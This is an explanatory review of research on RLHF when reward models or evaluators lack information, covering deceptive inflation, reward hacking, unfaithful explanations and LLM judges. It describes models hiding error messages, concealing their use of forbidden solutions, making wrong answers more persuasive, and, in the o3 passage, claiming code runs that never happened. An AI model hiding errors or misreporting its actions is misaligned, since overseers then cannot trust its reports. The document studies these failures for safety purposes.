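The worked example assumes that labelers can check everything and only the reward model lacks information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a human evaluator who sees only part of what a system did, while the policy sees everything. Let s be the full sequence of events, G(s) its true value and o(s) the part the evaluator sees. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and judges the result by its expected value under that belief. When each sequence always produces the same observations, RLHF learns the value

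G_obs(s) = E[ G(s′) | the evaluator's belief after seeing o(s) ]

where s′ stands for each sequence that the evaluator considers possible. Let J(π) be the average of G under policy π, and J_obs(π) the average of G_obs. Training then favours the policy with the highest J_obs, even if its J is lower.

The evaluator can be wrong in either direction. The overestimation error is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and the underestimation error is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues use their averages to define two failures relative to a reference policy:

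- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues prove that if training selects a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not maximise J_obs, the selected policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the optimal one. This is because G_obs − G always equals E⁺ − E⁻, so a policy that looks better than the optimal policy but is actually worse must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

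One of their examples is an assistant that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator sees only the log. Installing the drivers and stopping is worth 1, and installing both successfully is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails and the log shows an error, the total is −4. The assistant can also suppress error messages, which makes the total after a failure −4 − r, where r is how much the evaluator dislikes hidden errors.

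When the log shows only that the drivers installed successfully, the assistant may have stopped there or hidden a failure. Let h be the probability that the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure. The evaluator then values this log at 1 − h(5 + r). Hiding a failure looks better than showing it when this is higher than −4, so training favours suppressing errors if

h < 5 / (5 + r)

For example, with r = 5 and h = 0.2, the evaluator values the silent log at −1. The hidden failure is worth −9, so the evaluator overestimates it by 8. If the installation is worth attempting, the best policy is to attempt it with error messages on. RLHF instead selects the policy that hides the messages, which is deceptive inflation. In a small simulation, the policy changed at exactly the predicted value of h.

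Overjustification can occur when the evaluator is too suspicious. In another example, the assistant's log shows nothing whether it installs the NumPy package successfully or skips the installation. An evaluator who doubts that the installation took place may lead the assistant to produce a long log as proof, even though the evaluator would rather not read it.

The same definitions apply to the church date if the uninformed reward model is treated as the evaluator. It scores a date 0.4 whether the date is true or false, so it overestimates a false date, worth −1, by 1.4 and underestimates a true date, worth 1, by 0.6. When the policy is 40% sure, answering instead of abstaining raises the average score from 0 to 0.4 but lowers the average true value from 0 to −0.2, which is deceptive inflation by Lang and colleagues' definition.

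A better-informed reward model helps if the labels are accurate, but not if the evaluator didn't know the relevant fact and gave misleading labels.

Lang and colleagues tried to correct such labels by giving the learning system information about what the evaluator could see and would believe. This led to the best policy in three of four test cases. In the fourth, the feedback was consistent with more than one account of what the evaluator wanted. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the same approach but acknowledges that nobody can model a person's beliefs precisely.

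### When the policy is wrong about the reward

So far the policy has responded correctly to a flawed score. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead places the error in the policy's beliefs. The policy chooses between a fluent falsehood and a truthful answer that may sound less confident. The reward model approves the falsehood with probability p_F and the truthful answer with probability p_T. But the policy treats fluency and truth as opposite ends of one scale, so it assumes that if the reward model approves falsehoods with probability θ, it approves truthful answers with probability 1 − θ.

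The policy chooses the value of θ that best fits its experience. If a share m of its answers are fluent falsehoods, this value is

θ = m · p_F + (1 − m)(1 − p_T)

In Xu and colleagues' model, the policy prefers falsehoods when θ, its estimate of how often they win approval, is above 0.5. Suppose the reward model approves 90% of truthful answers and 70% of falsehoods. A policy with accurate beliefs would tell the truth. But a policy that already gives falsehoods more than two-thirds of the time will keep giving them, because it learns that they win approval and infers that truthful answers would not. Truth is the only stable outcome if the reward model approves truthful answers more than half the time and falsehoods less than half the time.

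If this model is right, a reward model with enough knowledge to prefer true answers on average might still not prevent hallucinations. Xu and colleagues report that experiments with six families of language models matched their predictions. But reinforcement learning can make high-scoring answers more likely without the policy holding a belief about how the reward works, so it is uncertain how closely a policy in RLHF follows their model.

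Xu and colleagues also consider a policy that misjudges the risk of detection, which matters for both the detection threshold and Saunders's penalty. Suppose the reward model in the worked example recognises half of all false claims. A known falsehood then loses 0.18 on average, but a policy that put the chance of detection below 0.39 would expect to gain from it. Experience would normally correct that estimate, but in Xu and colleagues' model it cannot if the policy is unable to represent a risk that high. Making detection more likely would then not change the policy's behaviour.

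## What happens in training when the reward model cannot check an answer?

When a reward model cannot check a claim, it tends to return the score that similar uncheckable claims had in its training data. Kang and colleagues showed this, then trained policies against two reward models, one of which had been trained to score such claims cautiously. The policy trained against the cautious reward model made far fewer false statements. Other experiments, in which the reward model lacked a document or a record of how the policy produced its answer, are harder to interpret.

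### The score for an unfamiliar claim

Kang and colleagues classed a trivia question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model got more than six of its 12 sampled answers wrong. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they classed a question as unfamiliar if the model gave the correct letter a probability below about 0.70 (a negative log probability above 0.36). The "unfamiliar" exam questions therefore included some that the model would usually have answered correctly.

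Pretraining leaves a model with few useful associations between an unfamiliar question and its answer, so fine-tuning struggles to fit each example separately. The model can still lower its loss by giving one output for all of them, which Kang and colleagues call a "blind guess":

P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, s_i)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples. L is the loss, s_i is the label or reward for example i, and P is a single distribution of outputs, the same for every question. If a reward model learns from labels of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, its blind guess is the share of unfamiliar examples labeled 1. The uninformed reward model gave every church date this same kind of average.

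To test the prediction, the team built two training sets for reward models from MMLU and two from trivia questions. In every set, half of the familiar examples were correct answers and half were incorrect, while the unfamiliar examples were either all correct or all incorrect. As the test questions became less familiar, reward models whose unfamiliar training examples were all correct gave scores closer to 1, even for wrong answers, and those whose unfamiliar examples were all incorrect gave scores closer to 0, even for right answers.

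This experiment covered only the two extremes. Real training data would contain a mixture, for which the blind guess is a score somewhere in between. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that many real questions are partly familiar and that their account barely covers these. They repeated some of their trivia experiments with Mistral 7B, another base model, and the policies trained from it behaved the same way, but the repeat did not include reward models.

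The policy experiments tested the effect of rewards by scoring a correct answer 2, a wrong answer −3, and abstaining either −3 or 0. A random guess on a four-option question scores 0.25 · 2 − 0.75 · 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, policies guessed more when abstaining scored −3 and abstained more when it scored 0. All scores were accurate, so the reward values led these policies to guess without any gap in the scorer's knowledge.

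Kang and colleagues also ran the kind of control that Wee and Baghdadi's comparison of small and large models lacked. They trained one model on a supervised dataset with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar trivia questions, and another on a dataset with the same number of "I don't know" answers assigned to questions at random. Only the first model abstained more often as questions became less familiar. The number of "I don't know" examples therefore cannot explain why it learned when to abstain.

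### Whose answers the reward model learns from

The main experiment used longer answers. Llama 2 7B first learned to write short biographies and plot summaries of books and films by imitating the opening sentences of Wikipedia entries. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for accuracy. A true claim earned 2 points and a false one lost 3, so including a claim raised the expected reward only if it had more than a 60% chance of being true.

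The labels came from FActScore, an automated system that breaks an answer into single facts and uses retrieved text to judge each one. FActScore was too slow and expensive to score every answer during reinforcement learning, so the team trained reward models on 10,000 labelled answers per task. Each reward model had one part that divided an answer into facts and another that predicted whether each fact was true. FActScore could therefore look facts up, but the reward models could not, as in the worked example with the church dates.

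The two reward models learned from different answers to the same prompts. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers for the "standard" reward model, and Llama 2 7B itself, after fine-tuning on the task, wrote those for the "conservative" one.

| Average share of facts that were true | Supervised fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model |
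|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The two policies trained with reinforcement learning stated about the same number of true facts, so the difference between them came from the false ones. The policy trained with the conservative reward model stated at least as many true facts as the supervised model and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an obscure puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward model described a series of short films featuring puppets, which was wrong only in calling the show "short films".

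The conservative reward model is cautious because its training answers came from a model with the same gaps in knowledge. When Llama 2 7B writes about someone it knows nothing about, it mostly invents details, and FActScore marks them false. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B can't check those details either, but it can learn that such details are usually wrong. GPT-3.5 knows more, so many of the details in its answers that Llama 2 7B can't check are true.

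Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the claims Llama 2 7B cannot check are correct in GPT-3.5's answers, but only 20% are correct in its own. If a correct claim is labeled 2 and an incorrect one −3, the average label for an uncheckable claim is 0.7 · 2 − 0.3 · 3 = 0.5 in GPT-3.5's answers and 0.2 · 2 − 0.8 · 3 = −2 in Llama 2 7B's. Training will push a policy to add uncheckable claims if each scores 0.5 and to leave them out if each scores −2.

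The measured scores fit this account. Kang and colleagues tested both reward models on answers from the supervised model, the starting point for reinforcement learning. The standard reward model scored answers to unfamiliar prompts far too high, and the conservative one did not.

The standard reward model had learned to treat a writer's claims as correct when the writer had information the model lacked. Schulman described a similar problem for imitation.

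The difference could also be due to writing style. The policy also started as a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, so the conservative reward model was scoring text much like its training data, while the standard one had learned from GPT-3.5's writing. Meta had found with Llama 2 that reward models can quickly lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of answer. Training another reward model on answers from a different model that knew about as little as Llama 2 7B would have helped separate the two explanations. Missing knowledge fits the errors better, because the overestimates grew as the prompts became less familiar. A difference in style alone would probably have affected familiar prompts as well.

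Training against the standard reward model still raised the share of true facts over the supervised model's, by 6 points for biographies and 9 for plots. But the supervised model was easy to improve on, because it had been trained on Wikipedia sentences, many of which presumably contained facts it hadn't already learned.

Both reward models started from the same base model as the policy. The paper states this for the conservative reward model and implies it for the standard one. The experiment therefore varied the reward models' training data but not their base model. Sharing a base model gave the standard reward model much the same pretrained knowledge as the policy, but did not stop it from overestimating answers about unfamiliar subjects.

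The policy had few facts that its reward model lacked in this experiment, so most of its false claims were probably guesses. The important gap was between the reward model and GPT-3.5. A small reward model trained on a much larger policy's answers could have a similar gap, because many of the claims it couldn't check would be true. This would be an indirect reason to match the reward model to the policy, but Kang and colleagues did not test it.

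A conservative reward model would also suppress more true claims if the policy were larger. A small reward model would give low scores to true claims that only the policy could verify, and the policy would learn to leave them out. Kang and colleagues saw no such loss of true facts, but their policy and reward models started from the same base model.

### A story the reward model never saw

A reward model may have all of the policy's stored facts and still lack the document that an answer is about. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which this happened, although the experiment was designed to test whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people.

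In the main task, a policy based on Llama 2 7B answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, many of them stories. It chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The team trained the policy separately against two reward models. One was specific to the task and had learned from human judgements of similar arguments. The other was general and had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two language models.

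The team also trained a policy to write programs. It had no large set of human judgements for this task, so it used a simple rule that rewarded a program for passing the problem's two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs in much the same way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. The rule's results correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different people's judgements.

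People then judged the answers from before and after reinforcement learning. The 35 people who judged answers to the story questions could see the passage but had only three minutes, too little time to read all of it. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

| Reward used in training | Change in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
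|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The answers became hardly any more accurate. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase means that its wrong answers became more persuasive.

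Before training, the model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. Its programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that people wrote. One program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

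Wen and colleagues also trained policies with a perfect reward, which depended only on whether the answer was correct or the program passed every test. Correctness rose, and people's tendency to accept wrong answers increased much less. This comparison, for which the judges saw a smaller sample of 160 questions, supports the argument that an accurate scorer removes much of the incentive to persuade.

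A later re-examination of the code found two problems with the story task. The reward models never received the story. During reinforcement learning, both scored an answer from the question, the two options and the policy's argument, and the task-specific reward model had also been trained without stories. An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward model's input without a story, but it lists the policy's input the same way, so readers could easily have assumed that both received the story.

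The policy received only the opening of each story because the code cut the text to 482 tokens, although Llama 2 can take 4,096. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that 88.6% of the shortened training stories and 86.4% of the shortened validation stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. With the full text, GPT-4o chose the correct answer for 95% of the training stories and 92% of the validation stories, so its judgements are reasonably credible.

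Without the story, the policy had little chance of improving its accuracy, and the reward model could not check its answers. The team's released supervised model chose option B 88.5% of the time. When the researchers who re-examined the work repeated the reinforcement learning, their policies settled on a single letter for about 98% of questions.

### What the missing story explains

The re-examination first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. It then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, and changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before choosing an answer. A further run kept the new model and prompts but removed the full stories again.

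| Run | Stories | Accuracy after training | Did reward rise as accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, repeated | Cut short for the policy, absent for the reward model | About 50% | Yes |
| New model and prompts, full stories | Complete for both | Above 70% | No |
| New model and prompts, no full stories | Cut short for the policy, absent for the reward model | Near 50%, the level of chance | No |

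With the new model and prompts, answers were no better than guesses until the stories were restored, and then most were correct. The missing stories therefore explain why accuracy could not improve much.

The missing stories do not by themselves explain the reward hacking (a rising reward with falling accuracy). The hacking disappeared in the last run even though the stories were still missing, so the new base model or the new prompts must have contributed. The re-examiners did not test those two changes separately. They argue that the original result is fragile either way, because it depended on a particular model or on details of the prompts.

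The last run doesn't rule out that the policy became more persuasive. Wen and colleagues mainly found that human approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same, and no people judged the answers in the new runs. A policy could be no more accurate than chance and still get better at defending its guesses.

In the last run, the reward model may also have had some indirect information about the story. The new prompts describe a checker that marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word. If the checker was still in use, the reward model could detect invented quotations without having the story, so this kind of bluff would earn less reward.

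None of these runs isolates a mismatch between the policy and the reward model. Both models usually lacked the information they needed in the original set-up, and both had it when given full stories. To measure the effect of a document missing from the reward model's context, researchers would have to give the full story to the policy alone. That policy might choose an answer despite having the information to identify it as wrong, whereas the original policy was mostly guessing.

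The original team replied that it had deliberately withheld part of the text from the reward model, because people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long text. Earlier research on supervision had also used judges who could not see the whole passage. The team still considered the behaviour unintended, because it had not prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. It added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this.

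A reward model that cannot see the source is a fair stand-in for a labeler who does not consult it, but the judges in the earlier research had help, including verified quotations and, in some versions, an opposing debater. The reply is also a weaker justification for withholding the story from the policy, because hurried supervision doesn't explain why the policy should be unable to read it. A policy that cannot find the right answer also has much less to gain from honesty.

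The programming result depends less on these problems. The code still cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The re-examiners said they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect, though they did not repeat the experiment with longer limits. The reward came from two simple tests, so it could not detect errors that only harder tests would reveal. This is the better of Wen and colleagues' results as evidence that a policy can learn to exploit a limited check.

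### Answers without a record of how they were made

Some of what a reward model needs to know is about what the policy itself did. A policy may explain how it reached an answer, or report that it ran some code, and the reward model has only the policy's account. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tests what happens when a reward model cannot compare an explanation with the process that produced the answer.

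In one task, Llama 3.1 8B solved multiple-choice maths problems. Its prompt included a "math book" with the solution, which it was instructed not to use. In the other task, the model filled in a missing pronoun in a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, with instructions to avoid gender stereotypes. The reward models received both the reply and the full prompt, including the math book and the instructions, but they had no evidence of whether the policy had used the solution or the stereotype.

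The scores gave the policy an incentive to hide its use of the solutions. Correct replies that disclosed using them scored well if the prompt did not forbid it. When the prompt forbade it, the reward model scored those replies lower, but correct replies that didn't mention the solutions still scored well. The policy could therefore use a forbidden solution without losing reward if it didn't disclose doing so.

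The team first tested this without further training, by generating several replies and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from 16 replies instead of one raised accuracy on the maths problems from 74.7% to 93.3% and lowered the share of explanations that admitted using the book from 2.2% to 1.2%. The rise in accuracy could also come from the reward model picking out correct solutions, as a good one should. The change in admissions is small because the model rarely admitted using the book even without this selection.

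A more direct test compared replies to each original prompt with replies to an altered version, which replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". The researchers counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only with the original prompt and did not mention the hint. This test can misclassify individual replies, because a model may change its answer by chance, but the overall rates are still informative.

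They then fine-tuned the policy with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The reward model chose the pairs by ranking ten replies to each prompt. The team also tried giving the reward model the missing information. If the policy gave the correct or stereotypical answer with the hint but not without it, they added a note that the reply had relied on the forbidden solution or on a stereotype.

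| Unfaithful explanations, by majority of 16 replies | Maths problems | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 27.6% | 12.7% |
| Smaller reward model (8 billion weights) | 35.8% | 12.4% |
| Smaller reward model with notes | 29.9% | 4.4% |
| Larger reward model (27 billion weights) | 39.0% | 26.0% |
| Larger reward model with notes | 34.3% | 15.2% |

The increase was clearest on the pronoun task, where the rate doubled in training against the larger reward model. That model's size did not help, which makes sense if it lacked information about the policy's behaviour. The smaller reward model shared the policy's base, Llama 3.1 8B, but training against it still led to more unfaithful explanations on the maths problems. The two reward models differ in family as well as size, so the results cannot show how much either factor mattered.

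The notes reduced unfaithful explanations on both tasks, but the evidence is less consistent on the maths problems. When the policy gave its single most likely reply instead of 16 varied ones, 24.8% of explanations were unfaithful with the larger reward model and no notes, compared with 25.6% when notes were added. The test had only 254 maths problems, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Ferreira and colleagues found a reduction in 14 of 16 comparisons across both tasks, both reward models and two versions of the note.

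The method depended on knowing in advance which part of the prompt the policy should not use. Most prompts have no obvious part to replace, so the notes would be difficult to produce in ordinary training. Still, a reward model given better information about the policy's behaviour encouraged misleading explanations less, even though the facts in its weights did not change.

Invented tool use presents a similar difficulty. In 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. According to a summary of the report on SegmentFault, a Chinese site for software developers, o3 frequently claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini models did so too. In one conversation, o3 claimed to have run code outside ChatGPT on a 2021 MacBook Pro and copied the numbers into its reply, and it gave the laptop's memory and Python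 version.

Transluce observed these replies, but its explanations for them are conjecture. It suggested several possible causes, including ordinary hallucination, a tendency to agree with users, and training that rewards only the final outcome. It also suggested that o3 discards its reasoning between turns. When a user asks how it obtained a number, the model may then have no record in its context of what it did.

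A reward model that reads only the conversation could not tell a real tool call from a claimed check on an invented laptop. If it preferred replies that described a careful check, training could encourage the policy to describe checks it had never made. Access to the log of tool calls would expose the false claim. But Transluce tested the model's replies, which cannot show what information the scorer had during training or whether it rewarded this behaviour.

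## Does checking an answer take the same knowledge as giving it?

A checker can sometimes confirm an answer that it could not have produced. This is easiest when the answer contains the evidence that it is correct, as a completed Sudoku does. A bare date contains no such evidence, so a checker needs some stored knowledge to judge it. The Llama 2 team's premise is therefore mostly right for recalled facts, although recognising a fact can take less knowledge than producing it.

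### Answers with and without evidence

To check a completed four-by-four Sudoku, a person confirms that every row, column and two-by-two box contains each number from 1 to 4, and that the numbers printed at the start are unchanged. The checker doesn't need to remember anything about the puzzle. Checking a mathematical proof is similar, as is checking a program with a thorough set of tests, or a quotation when the checker has the source.

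To check a claim that a village church dates from 1340, the checker must remember the date, look it up, or know something else that rules the claim out. Reading the claim more carefully doesn't help, because a false date of 1430 would look just as plausible.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls the advantage of checking over producing "computational" in cases like the Sudoku and "factual" in cases like the church. It also describes an aesthetic advantage, since many people can recognise great prose they couldn't write.

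Checking a factual answer can be easier than giving one because recognising something is often easier than recalling it. People who can't remember a name may still pick it out of a list. A language model checking a claim only has to choose between "true" and "false", but one answering a question has to produce the whole answer, and a mistake in any word can make it wrong.

Partial knowledge is also more useful for checking an answer than for giving one. For example, a reward model might have stored only that a tax record of 1390 mentions the church. It couldn't supply the date the church was built, but it could reject 1430.

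### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's answers improve when the model filters them by its own judgement. They call the improvement the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J( f[w(û_g)] ) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers and g is the model that checks them. J is the average quality of the answers, which in these tests is the share that are correct. The checker gives each answer a score û_g, and w converts the score into a weight. In the simplest case, w is 1 for answers that score above a threshold and 0 for the rest, so f[w(û_g)] describes only the answers above the threshold. When a model checks its own answers, f and g are the same.

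Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its filter keeps 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 correct and 18 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 40% to 64%, so the gap is 24 percentage points. A filter that keeps correct and wrong answers at the same rate has a gap of zero.

Song and colleagues tested base models from several families. They drew 128 answers to each question and one judgement of each answer. On mathematics problems, medium and large models had a positive gap whenever they reasoned before scoring. Some of the smallest models, including Llama 2 7B, had almost no gap or a negative one, even though they solved some of the problems.

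The team expected factual questions to be different, because a model that never learned a fact should be no better at recognising the answer than at giving it. They tested this on factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and compared the results with those for 288 small Sudoku puzzles.

| Qwen-2 model | Factual questions: accuracy | Factual questions: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
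|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 13.9% | 0.04 points | 0.6% | 0.04 points |
| 7 billion weights | 29.1% | 0.79 points | 2.1% | −0.07 points |
| 72 billion weights | 41.5% | 0.28 points | 8.8% | 16.99 points |

The factual gaps in the table come from the better of two filter settings. With the other setting, the gaps were between −0.05 and 0.02 points.

The Sudoku results show that checking an answer takes skill even when it requires no stored facts. Filtering almost tripled the largest model's accuracy, but the smaller models gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models lacked the reasoning ability to apply the rules, and that most models' pretraining data included worked examples of checking mathematics but not Sudoku.

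When different models wrote and checked the answers, the gap grew with the size of the checker and shrank with the size of the writer. Larger writers' errors are harder to detect, and a small checker did not always improve a large writer's answers. A small reward model could therefore have trouble judging a large policy's answers even on tasks that require little recall.

These models are now old, and the factual test has a further limit. The formula compares answers to the same question, so it measures whether a model can choose the best of its own attempts, not whether it can tell which questions it should not answer. Suppose a model is right about 90% of cathedral dates and 10% of village church dates, and it scores every cathedral answer 0.9 and every church answer 0.1. Filtering doesn't improve its answers to any question, so its gap is zero. Yet those scores would be enough to teach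 a policy to abstain on village churches.

### Newer measurements of factual checking

Davidson and colleagues dispute the finding that there is no gap between supplying a fact and checking it. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on 150 invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences. The researchers then tested whether each model could supply the correct answer, accept it when shown it, and reject a false one.

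All eight models learned to check the facts before they could produce them. For part of the training, some models checked facts with well above chance accuracy while producing almost no correct answers. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and then levelled off. Reward training also changes a model's weights after pretraining, so a reward model might still recognise facts it could no longer produce. However, the experiment did not test reward training, and its short, repetitive sentences are cleaner than ordinary training text.

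The team then tested commercial models on closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. To make false claims, they changed prices by up to 2%, scores by up to 10 points, and two of the five main lottery numbers. Half of the claims were false, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Produced the answer | Judged claims correctly | Expected from guessing on answers it couldn't produce | Accepted true claims | Rejected false claims |
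|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 73% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% | 78% | 56% |

Guessing could account for most of the large difference between the first two columns. If GPT 5.4 judged correctly whenever it could produce the answer and tossed a coin otherwise, it would get 45% + 0.5 · 55% = 72.5% of its judgements right. The fourth column repeats this calculation for each model, and five of the six models' actual scores are within two points of the calculated ones. These averages are therefore weak evidence that the models recognise facts they can't produce.

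The models may also recognize some answers that they can't give, which would be hard to see in the averages because these combine subjects the models know well with lottery numbers they mostly don't. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Its checking accuracy was therefore 84%, compared with the 75% expected if it knew half the scores and guessed on the rest. If the two rates are independent, it would accept the correct score and reject the false one in 70% of disputes, and do the reverse in only 2.4%.

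Smaller models in the same family were worse at rejecting false claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 83% of them, while Flash Lite rejected only 56% but still accepted 78% of true claims. A small reward model may therefore be a poor check on a larger model from the same family, even when it recognises most correct answers. Raising reasoning effort from low to medium hardly changed how many answers the models could produce, but it made the GPT models accept more claims, both true and false.

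A model can also recognise the right answer without rejecting the wrong one. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Commercial models showed a milder version of this with the weekly US song chart, where they were less likely to reject a false claim about a song's position if the song had held that position in a neighbouring week. A reward model with this weakness could score an outdated answer the same as the current one, even though a policy with the same weights would give the current one.

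Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues' test found no gap between recall and recognition because the models had seen those facts often enough for recall to catch up. This explanation seems incomplete, because the largest Qwen-2 model answered only 41% of the questions correctly. It could still be right if the model knew most of the facts either well or hardly at all.

The difference may also come from the wrong answers in the two tests. Song and colleagues used the model's own errors, which it had already given enough probability to generate. Davidson and colleagues' main results use altered answers that they supplied, though they also define a measure for a model's own answers. In RLHF, the reward model scores what the policy writes, so Song and colleagues' test is the closer match if the two models have the same knowledge.

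### Judges on questions they cannot answer

Developers often ask language models to grade answers, and testing these judges is another way to compare checking with answering. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced KUDGE, a test of such judges in Korean and English. Its hardest part used 99 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4o attempted each question 32 times, the team selected one correct and one incorrect solution, and the judge had to pick the correct one. An easier part used questions from four MMLU subjects, with solutions by a smaller model.

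| Accuracy, averaged over Korean and English | Easier questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| *Judges that write an analysis* | | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.0% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.3% | 56.1% |
| Mistral Large | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 75.3% | 35.9% |
| *Reward models* | | |
| OffsetBias 8B | 74.4% | 26.8% |
| FsfairX 8B | 78.9% | 18.2% |
| Skywork 8B | 72.6% | 15.2% |
| Skywork 27B | 81.0% | 9.6% |

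Guessing would give 50%. The best score on the hardest questions in either language was 64.6%, by Llama 3.1 405B in English. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current judges can do.

The reward models' accuracy is too low for missing knowledge alone to explain. A reward model that couldn't tell the two solutions apart would be right about half the time, but Skywork 27B scored the wrong solution higher about nine times out of ten, so something about the wrong solutions must have raised their scores. Skywork 27B was also the largest of the four reward models, and it came first on the easier questions but last on the hardest. This is evidence against Son and colleagues' suggestion that the reward models did badly because they were small.

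Son and colleagues reasoned that a judge must be able to solve a problem to grade the solution, but they did not check which questions each judge could answer. GPQA also requires a lot of reasoning, so these results do not test recall alone.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing this. An annotator inserted false statements into good Korean answers, and the team kept the 54 that all three reviewers recognised as false. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded these answers one at a time, each pointed out the error in only 9. When the change was a single word, GPT-4o found one error out of 34 and Claude found none.

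The judges did better when they saw the original answer alongside the altered one. GPT-4o then preferred the original 67% of the time and Claude 69%, while two reward models preferred it 43% and 39% of the time. With only 54 pairs, the reward models' results are compatible with guessing. The comparison probably helped the judges because it showed them where to look, and reinforcement learning rarely supplies two answers that differ in one fact. The judges also invented reasons for some of their choices (13 times for GPT-4o and 16 for Claude), so a correct preference doesn't always mean a judge found the error. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges notice that a cited document is out of date, and counts a fault as caught only if the judge names the right document and the right reason.

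*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison that KUDGE lacks. The team collected answers from six models to 160 questions on business and finance and 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Experts marked each answer correct or incorrect. Five of the models then served as judges, and the team separated the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

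In the main comparison, a judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer and chose between them. The team measured the judge's agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong | Questions it had got wrong, with an expert's answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
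| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Every judge did worse at grading answers to questions it had itself got wrong. Supplying the correct answer restored most or all of the agreement (last column), so the judges could usually grade those answers once they had the missing information. It is therefore unlikely that most of the drop occurred because these questions are harder to grade.

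Supplying GPT-4o's own answer instead lowered its agreement on questions it had got wrong from 0.30 to 0.16, presumably because it compared both candidates with its own mistake. On questions it had answered correctly, agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.86. The judges also accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, with or without a reference answer.

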